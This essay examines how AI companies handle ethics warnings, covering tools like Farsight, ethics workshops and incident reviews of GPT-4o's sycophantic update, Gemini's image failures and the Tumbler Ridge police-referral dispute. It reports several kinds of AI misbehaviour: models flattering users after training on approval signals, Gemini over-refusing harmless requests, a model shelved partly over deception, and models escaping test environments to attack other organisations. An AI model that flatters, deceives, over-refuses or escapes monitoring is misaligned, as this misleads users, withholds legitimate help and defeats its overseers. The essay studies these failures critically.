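The researchers tested both versions on 42 Google employees. Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then had up to 25 minutes to list the harms of a program that detects toxic text, using Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide that combined two existing resources. Finally, they had ten minutes to list the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

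| Aid used for the middle task | People | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 14 | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | 14 | +3.00 |
| Written guide | 14 | −0.14 |

This is a better test than most because people couldn't simply copy the software's suggestions in the last task. Before using an aid, most began with ways the technology could fail, but afterwards more of them began with who would use the technology and for what.

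Listing more harms isn't necessarily an improvement, and the average ratings of the harms' likelihood and severity didn't change significantly. But this result is weak evidence either way, because the seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, barely agreed with one another. When one participant suggested that a bad summary could damage a journalist's reputation, for example, three raters scored the likelihood of this harm as 1, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 4.

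According to the paper's discussion section, the full version of Farsight was more effective than Farsight Lite on all measures, but people who used Lite improved slightly more on the unaided task. The final task came immediately after the middle one, so the study did not test whether the benefit lasts.

Farsight didn't help people fix the problems it revealed. One participant said people have an "empathy quota", which warnings without remedies could use up. Another felt anxious about misuse they could do little to stop. Wang and colleagues compare this to hospitals, where staff stop reacting to alarms they can't act on. One participant said they would reconsider whether the application was worth developing, but the researchers didn't follow anyone's real products.

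Farsight already drafts part of an ethics review, and companies are going further. Meta, for instance, has moved to automate many of its risk reviews. Participants in the Farsight study were told to keep only harms they agreed with and would report to colleagues. A team with a deadline might keep the tool's whole list because a long list looks thorough. If another AI system scores the review, the team may also learn what scores well. A company could check whether its staff still understand the risks by taking the software away and asking them to explain the risks themselves, as the Farsight study did.

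### Google's moral imagination workshops

Google has also tried a slower approach, using workshops that last one or two days. *Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (Keeling, Lange and colleagues, 2024) defines moral imagination as the ability to recognise that one's view of a decision is limited and to imagine other views that reveal new considerations. *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-step workshop.

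1. **Reflection.** Participants discuss why they are building the product and what a world with it would look like if all went well. They agree on the values that matter most and look for conflicts between them.
2. **Expansion.** Facilitators present a story, written for that team, about its technology five or ten years in the future. The story ends on a cliffhanger. Participants take different roles and argue against each other, then list harms that their work could cause.
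3. **Evaluation.** Facilitators briefly introduce several moral theories as ways to examine a problem. The team uses them to try to agree on how to resolve a conflict of values.
4. **Action.** The team turns its conclusions into "responsibility objectives", which it can add to its official goals or product requirements.

The fourth step could especially help a team under pressure. A manager can more easily justify a week spent studying emotional reliance on a chatbot if that is one of the team's goals, although the work will still have to compete with growth goals.

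There is little evidence on whether the workshops work. The 2023 paper made a conceptual case for them and left their effectiveness to other research, which it said was under way. It gave the number of workshops as over 50 in one place and over 40 in another. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, drew on more than 70 workshops but had no formal outcome measures. Facilitators checked where possible whether teams had carried out their objectives, but didn't collect this information systematically.

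The facilitators analysed their own debriefings, workshop notes and interviews, and identified 23 ways a workshop can fail, which they present as hypotheses for others to test. For example, engineers may dismiss a facilitator who doesn't understand their technology, or minority views may go unspoken while the group settles on a superficial consensus. They also write that such failures "correlate with diminished outcomes", which is hard to establish without measuring outcomes.

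Google ran the workshops, and the people who ran them also assessed them. They know better than any outsider what happened in the sessions, but they have an interest in the programme's success. The teams also volunteered, and the researchers have no data on teams that declined. Keeping the workshops voluntary makes sense because engineers may resent having ethics imposed on them, but the teams with the tightest deadlines are probably the least willing to give up two days.

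The workshops are mainly for teams in the early stages of a project. One could help a chatbot team decide how much weight to give user approval in training, but it would come too late for a tester who becomes uneasy the day before launch.

Google could learn more with little effort by listing each team's responsibility objectives and having an outsider check six months later which ones had changed the product. If more teams apply than it can serve, it could also choose among them by lottery, as in the staggered trial of blocking rights proposed earlier.

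### Fairness toolkits and the choice of metric

A fairness toolkit is software that measures whether a model treats groups of people differently. Teams can easily misuse one by running every metric and picking a convenient result, because common definitions of fairness conflict.

Consider a model that approves loans. *Demographic parity* requires it to approve the same share of each group. *Equalised odds* requires it to approve the same share of each group's good borrowers, and also the same share of each group's bad borrowers. Suppose that a fraction b of a group would repay, and that the model approves a fraction t of those who would repay and a fraction f of those who wouldn't. The share of the group that it approves is

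t × b + f × (1 − b).

Under equalised odds, t and f are the same for every group. If b differs between groups, their approval rates must differ too, which violates demographic parity. The only exception is when t equals f, which makes the model useless because it approves good and bad borrowers equally often.

For example, suppose that 60 of 100 loan applicants in group A would repay, and 40 of 100 in group B. A perfect model approves those 60 people from A and 40 from B, so it satisfies equalised odds but fails demographic parity. If the bank instead approves the best 50 from each group, it satisfies demographic parity but fails equalised odds, because it rejects ten people in A who would have repaid and accepts ten in B who won't. In both cases, the team can report that it met one of the two fairness criteria.

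The toolkit can't settle which definition is right for a product, because that depends on why the groups differ and on what a wrong decision does to people. A team should therefore choose its metric, and write down its reasons, before seeing the results. Colleagues in other roles can help. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023) describes a data scientist who worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness metrics through real healthcare situations. The data scientist said this kind of work made technical staff more aware of how a model might harm users.

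A more basic problem is that many teams put functional features ahead of fairness. Sixteen of the 26 practitioners interviewed for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) did so. Toolkits are also less useful for chatbots than for loan decisions. In 2019, practitioners told Holstein and colleagues that they couldn't express fairness in a chatbot as a difference in performance between groups.

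### Practitioners' own tactics

Staff also invent their own methods. For *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 practitioners at ten organisations. They identified ten "value levers", an existing term for activities that get colleagues to discuss values. The practitioners used different levers for different difficulties.

| Difficulty | Examples of levers |
|---|---|
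| The company's procedures are inconsistent | Certification by an outside organisation |
| A few enthusiasts do all the work | Role play, panels with outside groups, visits to users |
| Discussions stay superficial | Exercises in which people argue from a colleague's position |
| Values seem too abstract | Model cards (short standard descriptions of a model), visual tools |
| Colleagues disagree about what a value requires | Office hours with an expert, stories about users |

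In one office-hours session, a team disagreed about features meant to explain the AI's output to users. The facilitator asked them to imagine a woman who has had a miscarriage and keeps seeing content about babies. Even a good explanation of why she sees it might upset her. An example like this can help engineers see a problem they would not see from a general principle about transparency.

Most of these activities need much less time than a two-day workshop, and staff can often start them without permission. But Varanasi and Goyal recruited people who already worked on responsible AI, and they didn't test whether any of the activities had changed a product. The praise for certification came from a policy director at an organisation that provides it.

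Other tactics are less open. One person who prepared discussion exercises wrote the most controversial points in the team's own voice, so that people wouldn't feel outsiders were scrutinising them. The practitioner who wanted to add fairness to privacy reviews meant to make the change seem "minimally different" from what the company already required. These tactics are sometimes called soft resistance, because staff try to change a company's practices while appearing to work as usual. A designer could do the same by always using a distressed person as the example user in product demonstrations.

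Soft resistance is safer than open objection for people with little power, and it may influence many small decisions. But it leaves no record of the objection, so the people deciding on a launch may never learn of the concern. It may also end when the designer leaves.

### Presenting an ethical concern as a business risk

Someone who worries that a chatbot will hurt people can instead warn managers that it will embarrass the company or drive customers away. Managers often need an argument like this because ethics work seldom improves their metrics. In the 2020 study by Madaio and colleagues, one practitioner suggested making fairness a metric by rating every product manager green, yellow or red and having a vice-president review the ratings each quarter.

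The business argument is often true as well as convenient. OpenAI had to withdraw its sycophantic update publicly, so a warning about that risk would have been accurate. In the earlier illustration, a team that ignored a warning bore only a share s of the harm. Someone making the business case is telling the team that s is larger than it thought. If they are right, the team will make a better decision even if it cares only about the company.

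The objection is that s is sometimes small. An honest business case will then fail, and the team may drop the ethical concern too. A program manager told Varanasi and Goyal about a project to automate street lighting. The manager's team wanted to prioritise areas with more crime, for safety. The client replied that people there would only vandalise the lights again and repairs would pile up. The request went into the backlog, and the team stopped pursuing it. The residents weren't the client, so their safety had no clear business value. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) likewise found that business imperatives led companies to put customers ahead of marginalised groups.

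Relying on business arguments may also teach a team that only risks to the company are taken seriously. People may then stop mentioning other harms and eventually stop noticing them, which would be a form of ethical fading. Business arguments can also turn ethics into marketing. A research director who supported making AI systems explainable worried that the company's real message to users was "please buy our software".

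A concerned employee can reduce these risks by describing the harm first and giving the business risk as a separate reason. If the business risk turns out to be small, the team still has the harm to consider. This is especially important for sycophancy, which may be good for business. A tester of GPT-4o who relied on business arguments alone would have had to persuade the team that a popular model was about to become an embarrassment.

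## Incident reviews of releases that went wrong

GPT-4o became an embarrassment within about three days of its April 2025 update. OpenAI published two explanations in the week after it withdrew the update, and later that year two New York Times reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Outsiders can therefore study this launch decision through both the company's account and its employees' accounts, which is rare.

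### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored its use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, was short. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It didn't mention its testers, so a reader could easily have concluded that nobody had noticed a problem before the launch. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin". He was delighted with the second explanation, published on 2 May, which reminded him of a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a system goes down.

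In the second post, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases the chatbot's memory of a user also made the sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

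OpenAI reported that the offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, the hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. The company considered whether to hold back an update with good results because of these impressions alone. It launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it described as "the wrong call."

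This admission is unusually frank, because OpenAI could have blamed the lack of a sycophancy test and left out the testers, as it had a few days earlier.

### What employees told the New York Times

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports the employees' version. Engineers had made many versions of the update, each in a slightly different way. OpenAI picked the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety and tested them on some of its users. One version, which came to be called HH inside the company, stood out. Users preferred its answers, and four employees said that users were also more likely to come back to it each day.

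Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did a vibe check on HH. A member of the team said that HH felt off. It pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI still released HH.

Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it answered that the idea had potential. On Sunday OpenAI decided to go back to GG, a version from late March. The next day the ChatGPT teams met in an improvised war room and traced the problem to the training, which had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. They concluded above all that they urgently needed tests for sycophancy. They were already working on some, but Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022.

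GG, the version OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, also reports that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

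OpenAI told its users that they now had a version with "more balanced" responses, which was presumably true compared with HH. Restoring GG was a second decision with an ethical side, although the review presents it simply as the fix. The company was accepting some flattery to keep a more capable model that hundreds of millions of people would use each day.

### Where the accounts part

The two accounts conflict most directly over what the testers noticed. OpenAI says they had a vague feeling about tone, while the employees say they had identified the problem as sycophancy and had a Slack channel for discussing it. Both accounts could be literally true if the testers discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it as a test result. Each side also has a reason to slant its account, because a vague warning makes the launch easier to forgive and a precise one makes the testers look better.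 The dated messages in the Slack channel would largely settle the question.

The accounts may also differ on the order of events. OpenAI lists spot checks before A/B tests in its description of the release process, but doesn't say they always happen in that order. In the Times's account, the vibe check came after users had already preferred HH. If so, the testers had to argue against a version that was already favoured, and people tend to defend a choice they have committed to.

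The biggest omission concerns incentives. OpenAI wrote that users "liked" HH, but not that they came back to it more often. Its general description of A/B tests mentions "usage patterns", which would include return visits, but few readers would guess how much these mattered to the business. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. He said this was controversial because OpenAI's researchers didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the update, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

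OpenAI's spokeswoman Hannah Wong defended the measure on the grounds that people return to a useful product. They often do, but they may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them, and the return rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons. The team therefore had less evidence for HH than it seemed to have, because flattery could raise all its main signs of success.

None of this proves that anybody chose HH to increase usage. A manager could have looked at the return rate and sincerely concluded that people found the model helpful. Ethical fading would look roughly like this to the manager, and so would an honest misreading of the data.

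OpenAI's review also begins its account late. It attributes the failure to an unlucky combination of changes in a single update, whereas Wall Street Journal reporters Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, describe a longer reliance on users' approval, a source of training data they call controversial. Jonathan Low's blog post *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025) reproduces their article at greater length. People who worked on GPT-4o told the reporters that early versions trained heavily on users' preferences had shown little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, but had done far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. Engineers kept using users' preferences in later updates, although some staff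 had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

If this is right, the testers in April 2025 were raising a version of an objection that colleagues had already made without success. The earlier decision was probably more important, and OpenAI doesn't discuss it in its review. But these sources were anonymous and spoke after the model had become notorious, so they may remember the objections as clearer than they were.

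### The promised changes

OpenAI ended its review with six promises. Some would be much easier for outsiders to check than others.

| Promise | Evidence that OpenAI had kept it |
|---|---|
| Explicitly approve the model's behaviour for each launch, and block launches over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's impression | A release that OpenAI delays because testers disliked it, despite good numbers |
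| Give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision | Records of what testers reported and how the decision answered them |
| Sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch | Public invitations to do so |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Sycophancy scores for each new model |
| Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec | Published results for each part of the Model Spec |
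| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Release notes |

The first promise is the most important because it would have changed the result in April. In principle, a tester could now stop a release because of a bad feeling alone.

OpenAI can't block a launch every time somebody dislikes the model's tone, but it didn't say how strong an impression has to be, how many testers must share it or who decides. An executive who ships over a tester's objection can always say the objection wasn't serious enough. Later events don't settle whether OpenAI has kept its promise. In December 2025, according to the Journal's sources, executives overruled some employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it. That wasn't necessarily a breach, since the employees may have wanted a more capable model and had no concerns about its behaviour. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 for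 reasons that included deception, which is easier to demonstrate than an odd tone.

In the shorter post, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose between several default personalities. Offering this choice respects that people want different things from a chatbot, but it also makes users responsible for how much the model flatters them, and someone in a fragile state may choose badly.

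None of the promises concerned usage targets.

### The Code Orange memo

OpenAI declared a "code orange" over sycophancy in the spring of 2025, according to the Journal, and put more people and money into the problem. In August it released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Many users hated it and complained that it was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored paying customers' access to GPT-4o.

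In October Turley announced another Code Orange to all employees, this time about competition. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

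The memo is better evidence about incentives than a public review, because OpenAI wrote it for its own staff. In it, OpenAI set a numerical target and a date, and said that the safer product was part of the problem. The memo doesn't show that anyone made a bad decision to reach the target. OpenAI was still working on safety that month, and reported a 65% cut in the rate of answers that fell short of its mental health guidelines. A company can also reasonably want a safe model that people enjoy using, since users who dislike it may go to a less careful competitor.

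Still, the promise to listen to testers has no numerical target. A team that had reached 4.8% growth in mid-December would be close to its goal, like the students in Schweitzer and colleagues' study, who lied most often when they were one word short of theirs. If a tester then said that a new version felt too eager to please, the team would know precisely what it might lose by delaying but have only a rough idea of what the delay might prevent.

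Schechner and colleagues report that in a memo that December, Altman asked staff for "better use of user signals". Such data had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep these signals from having too much influence, and that it balanced them with expert review. It may well have learned to use them safely, but they were also very tempting, because they had raised engagement by what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

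OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback. To Vima reports that officials said in internal meetings that the company was retiring the model because it found the potential for harm difficult to contain. There was no hint of this reason in the public review. But one man credited GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions, most of them to save the model. A fair account has to include these people, although their gratitude and their number don't show that the flattery was good for them.

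### Google's account of Gemini's images

Google's review of a failure in February 2024 is much less revealing. Three weeks after adding image generation to its Gemini chatbot, the company stopped the feature from producing pictures of people because some were inaccurate or offensive. Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players, because its users come from all over the world. But it hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as people in a particular historical setting. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

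Raghavan, a senior vice-president, describes the faults clearly but says almost nothing about the decision to launch. His post doesn't mention what Google had tested, whether anyone had raised a doubt, who approved the feature or whether there was a deadline. He promises "extensive testing" before the feature returns, which raises the question of how much testing Google did before the first release. Asking the model for a few historical scenes would have been an obvious check.

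Google told its staff more than it told the public. In a note to employees, quoted by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai promised structural changes and "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming". He probably wouldn't have promised a better launch process if the existing one had worked, so the note suggests that Google thought the problem went beyond a tuning error. This is weak evidence, though, because a chief executive may promise broad improvements after any public embarrassment.

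Google tuned Gemini to treat people fairly, but it still produced offensive pictures. The case shows that releases can go wrong for reasons other than putting profit before ethics. Staff who add a safeguard may be less suspicious of it than of a feature designed to increase revenue, so safeguards need sceptical testers too.

OpenAI admitted that it had made a bad decision, while Google admitted that its product was faulty. An admission like OpenAI's is more useful to other companies because all of them will have to decide what to do when a tester is uneasy about a release, and few will ever make Google's tuning error. Neither company's public account mentions competitors or growth.

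### Warnings about monitoring in 2026

Neither account of the GPT-4o decision mentions a deadline, but in a later case OpenAI executives gave one as a reason to their own staff. A New York Times story, republished by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), describes emails from two employees to top executives. The employees were worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models while testing what they could do. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further security measures. Months later, its models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations.

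The reporters saw the messages, so this evidence is stronger than most of what employees said about HH. The employees wrote down their concern before the incident, so hindsight could not have made it sound more definite.

The executives did reply to the employees, despite the headline that OpenAI ignored them. But the employees had asked about the monitoring, and the reply was about the schedule. The executives could have addressed the concern by arguing, for example, that the existing monitoring was good enough or that the models were too weak to need more. Either reason could have been wrong, but the employees could have challenged it more easily than a release date set by somebody above them.

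The deadline also put pressure on the tests of how capable the models were. The people deciding on a launch need those results, so rushing the tests to keep the date can weaken the decision before anyone meets to make it.

It remains unclear whether better monitoring would have prevented the incident and how many other warnings the executives were dealing with. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and must improve faster, according to a Chinese summary of the story by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. The two employees had reached the top of the company with their concern, so a lack of channels wasn't the obstacle.

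### Hindsight and the warnings nobody reviews

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. It also makes people remember being surer of the result than they were. A tester who found HH's tone a little strange in April could honestly remember, by November, having spotted dangerous flattery. Readers of OpenAI's review have a similar problem, because it is very hard to judge the testers' vague unease without thinking about what happened next.

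It is fairer to judge the team by what it could have known on 24 April. OpenAI described its choice as either launching the update or withholding it on subjective grounds alone. If those were the only options, launching was defensible, since the complaint was vague, the numbers were good and the company could reverse the release within days. But the staff also knew that they had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, that the new version had trained on users' approval and that flattery was against the Model Spec. Those facts justified a third option, spending a day or two finding out what felt off. For example, somebody could have asked HH for its opinion of 20 terrible business ideas. So even without hindsight, the team was wrong not to look into a warning it could have checked quickly.

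Hindsight also affects which warnings the public hears about. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. Within weeks, AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cited five people familiar with the matter who said staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Those staff may have been right from the start, but their concerns might never have made the news if nobody had planted a device, and readers still don't know which other staff concerns from 2022 came to nothing.

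Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose that a company makes 100 releases and that five have a serious fault. Its testers feel uneasy about four of the five faulty releases and about 19 of the 95 sound ones. That makes 23 warnings, of which the share that prove right is

4 ÷ 23 ≈ 0.17.

If the company ships everything and reviews each failure, it will write five reviews, and in four of them a tester will have warned about the problem. Someone who reads only the reviews will conclude that the company should always listen to its testers. The 19 false warnings don't appear in the reviews, because nothing went wrong and nobody had a reason to write about them.

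The testers in this example are still worth listening to. Of the 77 releases that worried nobody, only one was faulty, so a warning raises the chance of a serious fault from about 1% to 17%. In the earlier illustration of who bears the harm from ignoring a warning, the company and its users together gained by waiting when that chance was above 5%, but the team gained only when it was above 20%. At 17%, a team could therefore be right that most warnings are false, and act in its own interest by ignoring them, even though the company and its users together would be better off if it waited.

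Incident reviews also leave out the warnings that a team acts on, and a faulty release can go unreviewed if users don't complain loudly enough. GG was already flattering users in March, but OpenAI's review covers the update that replaced it.

A company could fill these gaps by keeping a log. Before seeing any A/B results, each tester would write down what seemed wrong, how likely a serious fault was and what evidence would change their mind. Some weeks after the launch, a colleague would add what had happened, even if nothing had gone wrong. It might take several years to collect enough serious faults for a reliable estimate, but managers would eventually know how often their testers are right. The company's lawyers might object, since a list of warnings that managers overruled would be awkward in court.

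Like any honest incident review, the log would also need people who are willing to contribute to it. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). Two of them had worked on the investigation into that year's escape from testing. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms, and that the way OpenAI communicated their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives one side of a dispute and can't show how widespread the fear is. But if some of their colleagues have become more guarded, OpenAI's next incident reviewers will find it harder to learn who had doubts before the release.

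## User complaints and flagged accounts: how escalations are decided

Once a chatbot is in public use, many warnings about it come from outside the product team. Users write to the support desk, or occasionally to the chief executive, and software scans conversations for signs of danger. Each warning passes from person to person until somebody acts on it or closes the case. The first people to handle it see the user's own words but can do little about them, while those who can call the police or change the product may see only a summary.

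### From a flag to a phone call

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out how the company handles conversations that may point to violence.

1. **Detection.** Software looks for possible violations, using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), AI models that reason about what they read, and lists of blocked material.
2. **First review.** A trained reviewer reads the flagged messages, the conversation around them and any pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation that leads to a ban, or pass the case on.
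3. **Investigation.** In a small number of cases, staff assess the risk in more depth against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. **Referral.** OpenAI tells the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Banned users can appeal. OpenAI doesn't say in this description who makes the final decision to call the police. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, says the investigators and the legal department both report to him (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). A complaint to the support desk takes a different route, starting with automated replies. The user may then reach a support agent, who has to recognise a serious case and hand it to a specialist team.

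Context can disappear at each of these steps. Software detects only what people have set it up to detect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. A reviewer can read what a user wrote but, for privacy reasons, has limited access to other information, and probably can't tell whether the user owns a gun or is writing a thriller.

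A reviewer may start by asking whether a user is dangerous, but by the time the case reaches a lawyer or an executive, the question is often whether it meets the criteria for a referral. A rule has then largely replaced judgement. Using a rule means that similar users get the same treatment and that a nervous reviewer doesn't report every violent short story, but it also lets everyone involved follow the procedure without deciding whether the result makes sense.

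### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, according to the police, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a member of staff at a school, wounded about 25 other people and killed herself. Within two weeks OpenAI confirmed that it had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

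OpenAI's fullest explanation is a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, from its vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system detected the account and that human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to inform the police. They banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. After the suspect's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

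The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff argued over whether to alert Canadian police about a ChatGPT user, but two summaries of its report differ on who made the decision. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, the user described scenes of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some saw a sign of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police, but management decided against it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, writes that the staff themselves decided not to, after a debate. The difference matters because a group that dismisses its own concerns has a different problem from one whose managers overrule it.

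The plaintiffs allege that executives overruled the staff. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, and on 2 September people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed 30 more complaints. According to Bond, the new complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, rejected the recommendation. One complaint attributes the decision to Lehane, who is not a defendant, or somebody in his chain of command, and says Altman ratified it. The plaintiff makes this claim "on information and belief", which means believing it to be true without knowing it first-hand.

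Kwon told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to him. He also called it "completely untrue" that political or public relations considerations played a part. These denials are specific, and the plaintiffs would need documents or testimony to overcome them. But in the statement Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't address whether the investigators recommended a referral, or who turned it down if they did. The investigators report to Kwon, so he is well placed to know, and he has an obvious interest in defending the decision.

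British Columbia filed its own suit against OpenAI on 21 September. The province alleges that reviewers recommended a referral and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). No court had tested these claims by then.

| Question | OpenAI's account | The Journal's report, as summarised elsewhere | Plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
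| What did the software find? | A violation of the usage policy | Descriptions of gun violence over several days | "Gun violence activity and planning" |
| What did staff advise? | Not addressed in O'Leary's letter or Kwon's quoted statement | Some urged managers to contact the police | Investigators recommended telling the RCMP |
| Who decided? | Not named, but not Lehane | Management in one summary, the staff in another | Lehane or his team, with Altman's approval |
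| Why no referral? | No credible and imminent planning | The same, from a company spokeswoman | To protect the company's image |

OpenAI has asked the Californian court to send the cases to Canada, arguing that the witnesses and much of the evidence about the causes of the shooting are there, beyond the court's power to compel (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, responds that the decision not to call the police was made in the United States. Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

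The most important evidence is the conversation, which OpenAI has refused to give to the province. Until it is released, nobody outside the company can say whether the worried employees had read something close to a plan or very unpleasant fiction. Failing to call the police would be hard to defend if it was a plan, but may have been a reasonable decision with a terrible outcome if it was fiction.

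### What "imminent" leaves out

The rule requires a danger to be both "credible", meaning that somebody is likely to act, and "imminent", meaning that they will act soon. The shooting came almost eight months after the ban, so an employee who said in June 2025 that no attack was imminent would have been right. Requiring both conditions excludes people who plan slowly, even though an early warning would give the police, a doctor or a school the most time to help.

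The ban was also a poor substitute for a referral. It treated a possible danger to other people as a breach of the terms of service, and the user opened another account. If the reviewers' concern had been linked to her rather than to her account, her return might have prompted another review. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who came back, but it failed in this case.

The suspect had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on Roblox, a gaming platform, and joined online discussions of gun enthusiasts' videos. One company could see the chats and another the game, while local people knew things about her that neither company did. This is a decent argument for reporting earlier, since the police can combine information from all of them, and for distrusting any one company's opinion that a threat isn't credible.

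The June decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. O'Leary's letter doesn't say how many accounts OpenAI's staff had debated or referred to the police, so readers can't compare this case with the ones that came to nothing. If a dozen employees held such a discussion every week, the disagreement in June was routine, but if they did so twice a year, it should have carried far more weight.

### The case for a high threshold

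In 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* disclosed that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others, and could refer imminent threats to law enforcement. The company did not refer self-harm cases because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. The disclosure angered people who thought OpenAI was too willing to call the police, and Al-Sibai, writing for Futurism, described users as "incensed". After the shooting, the law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, still argued that companies should disclose more about their practices instead of reporting more people.

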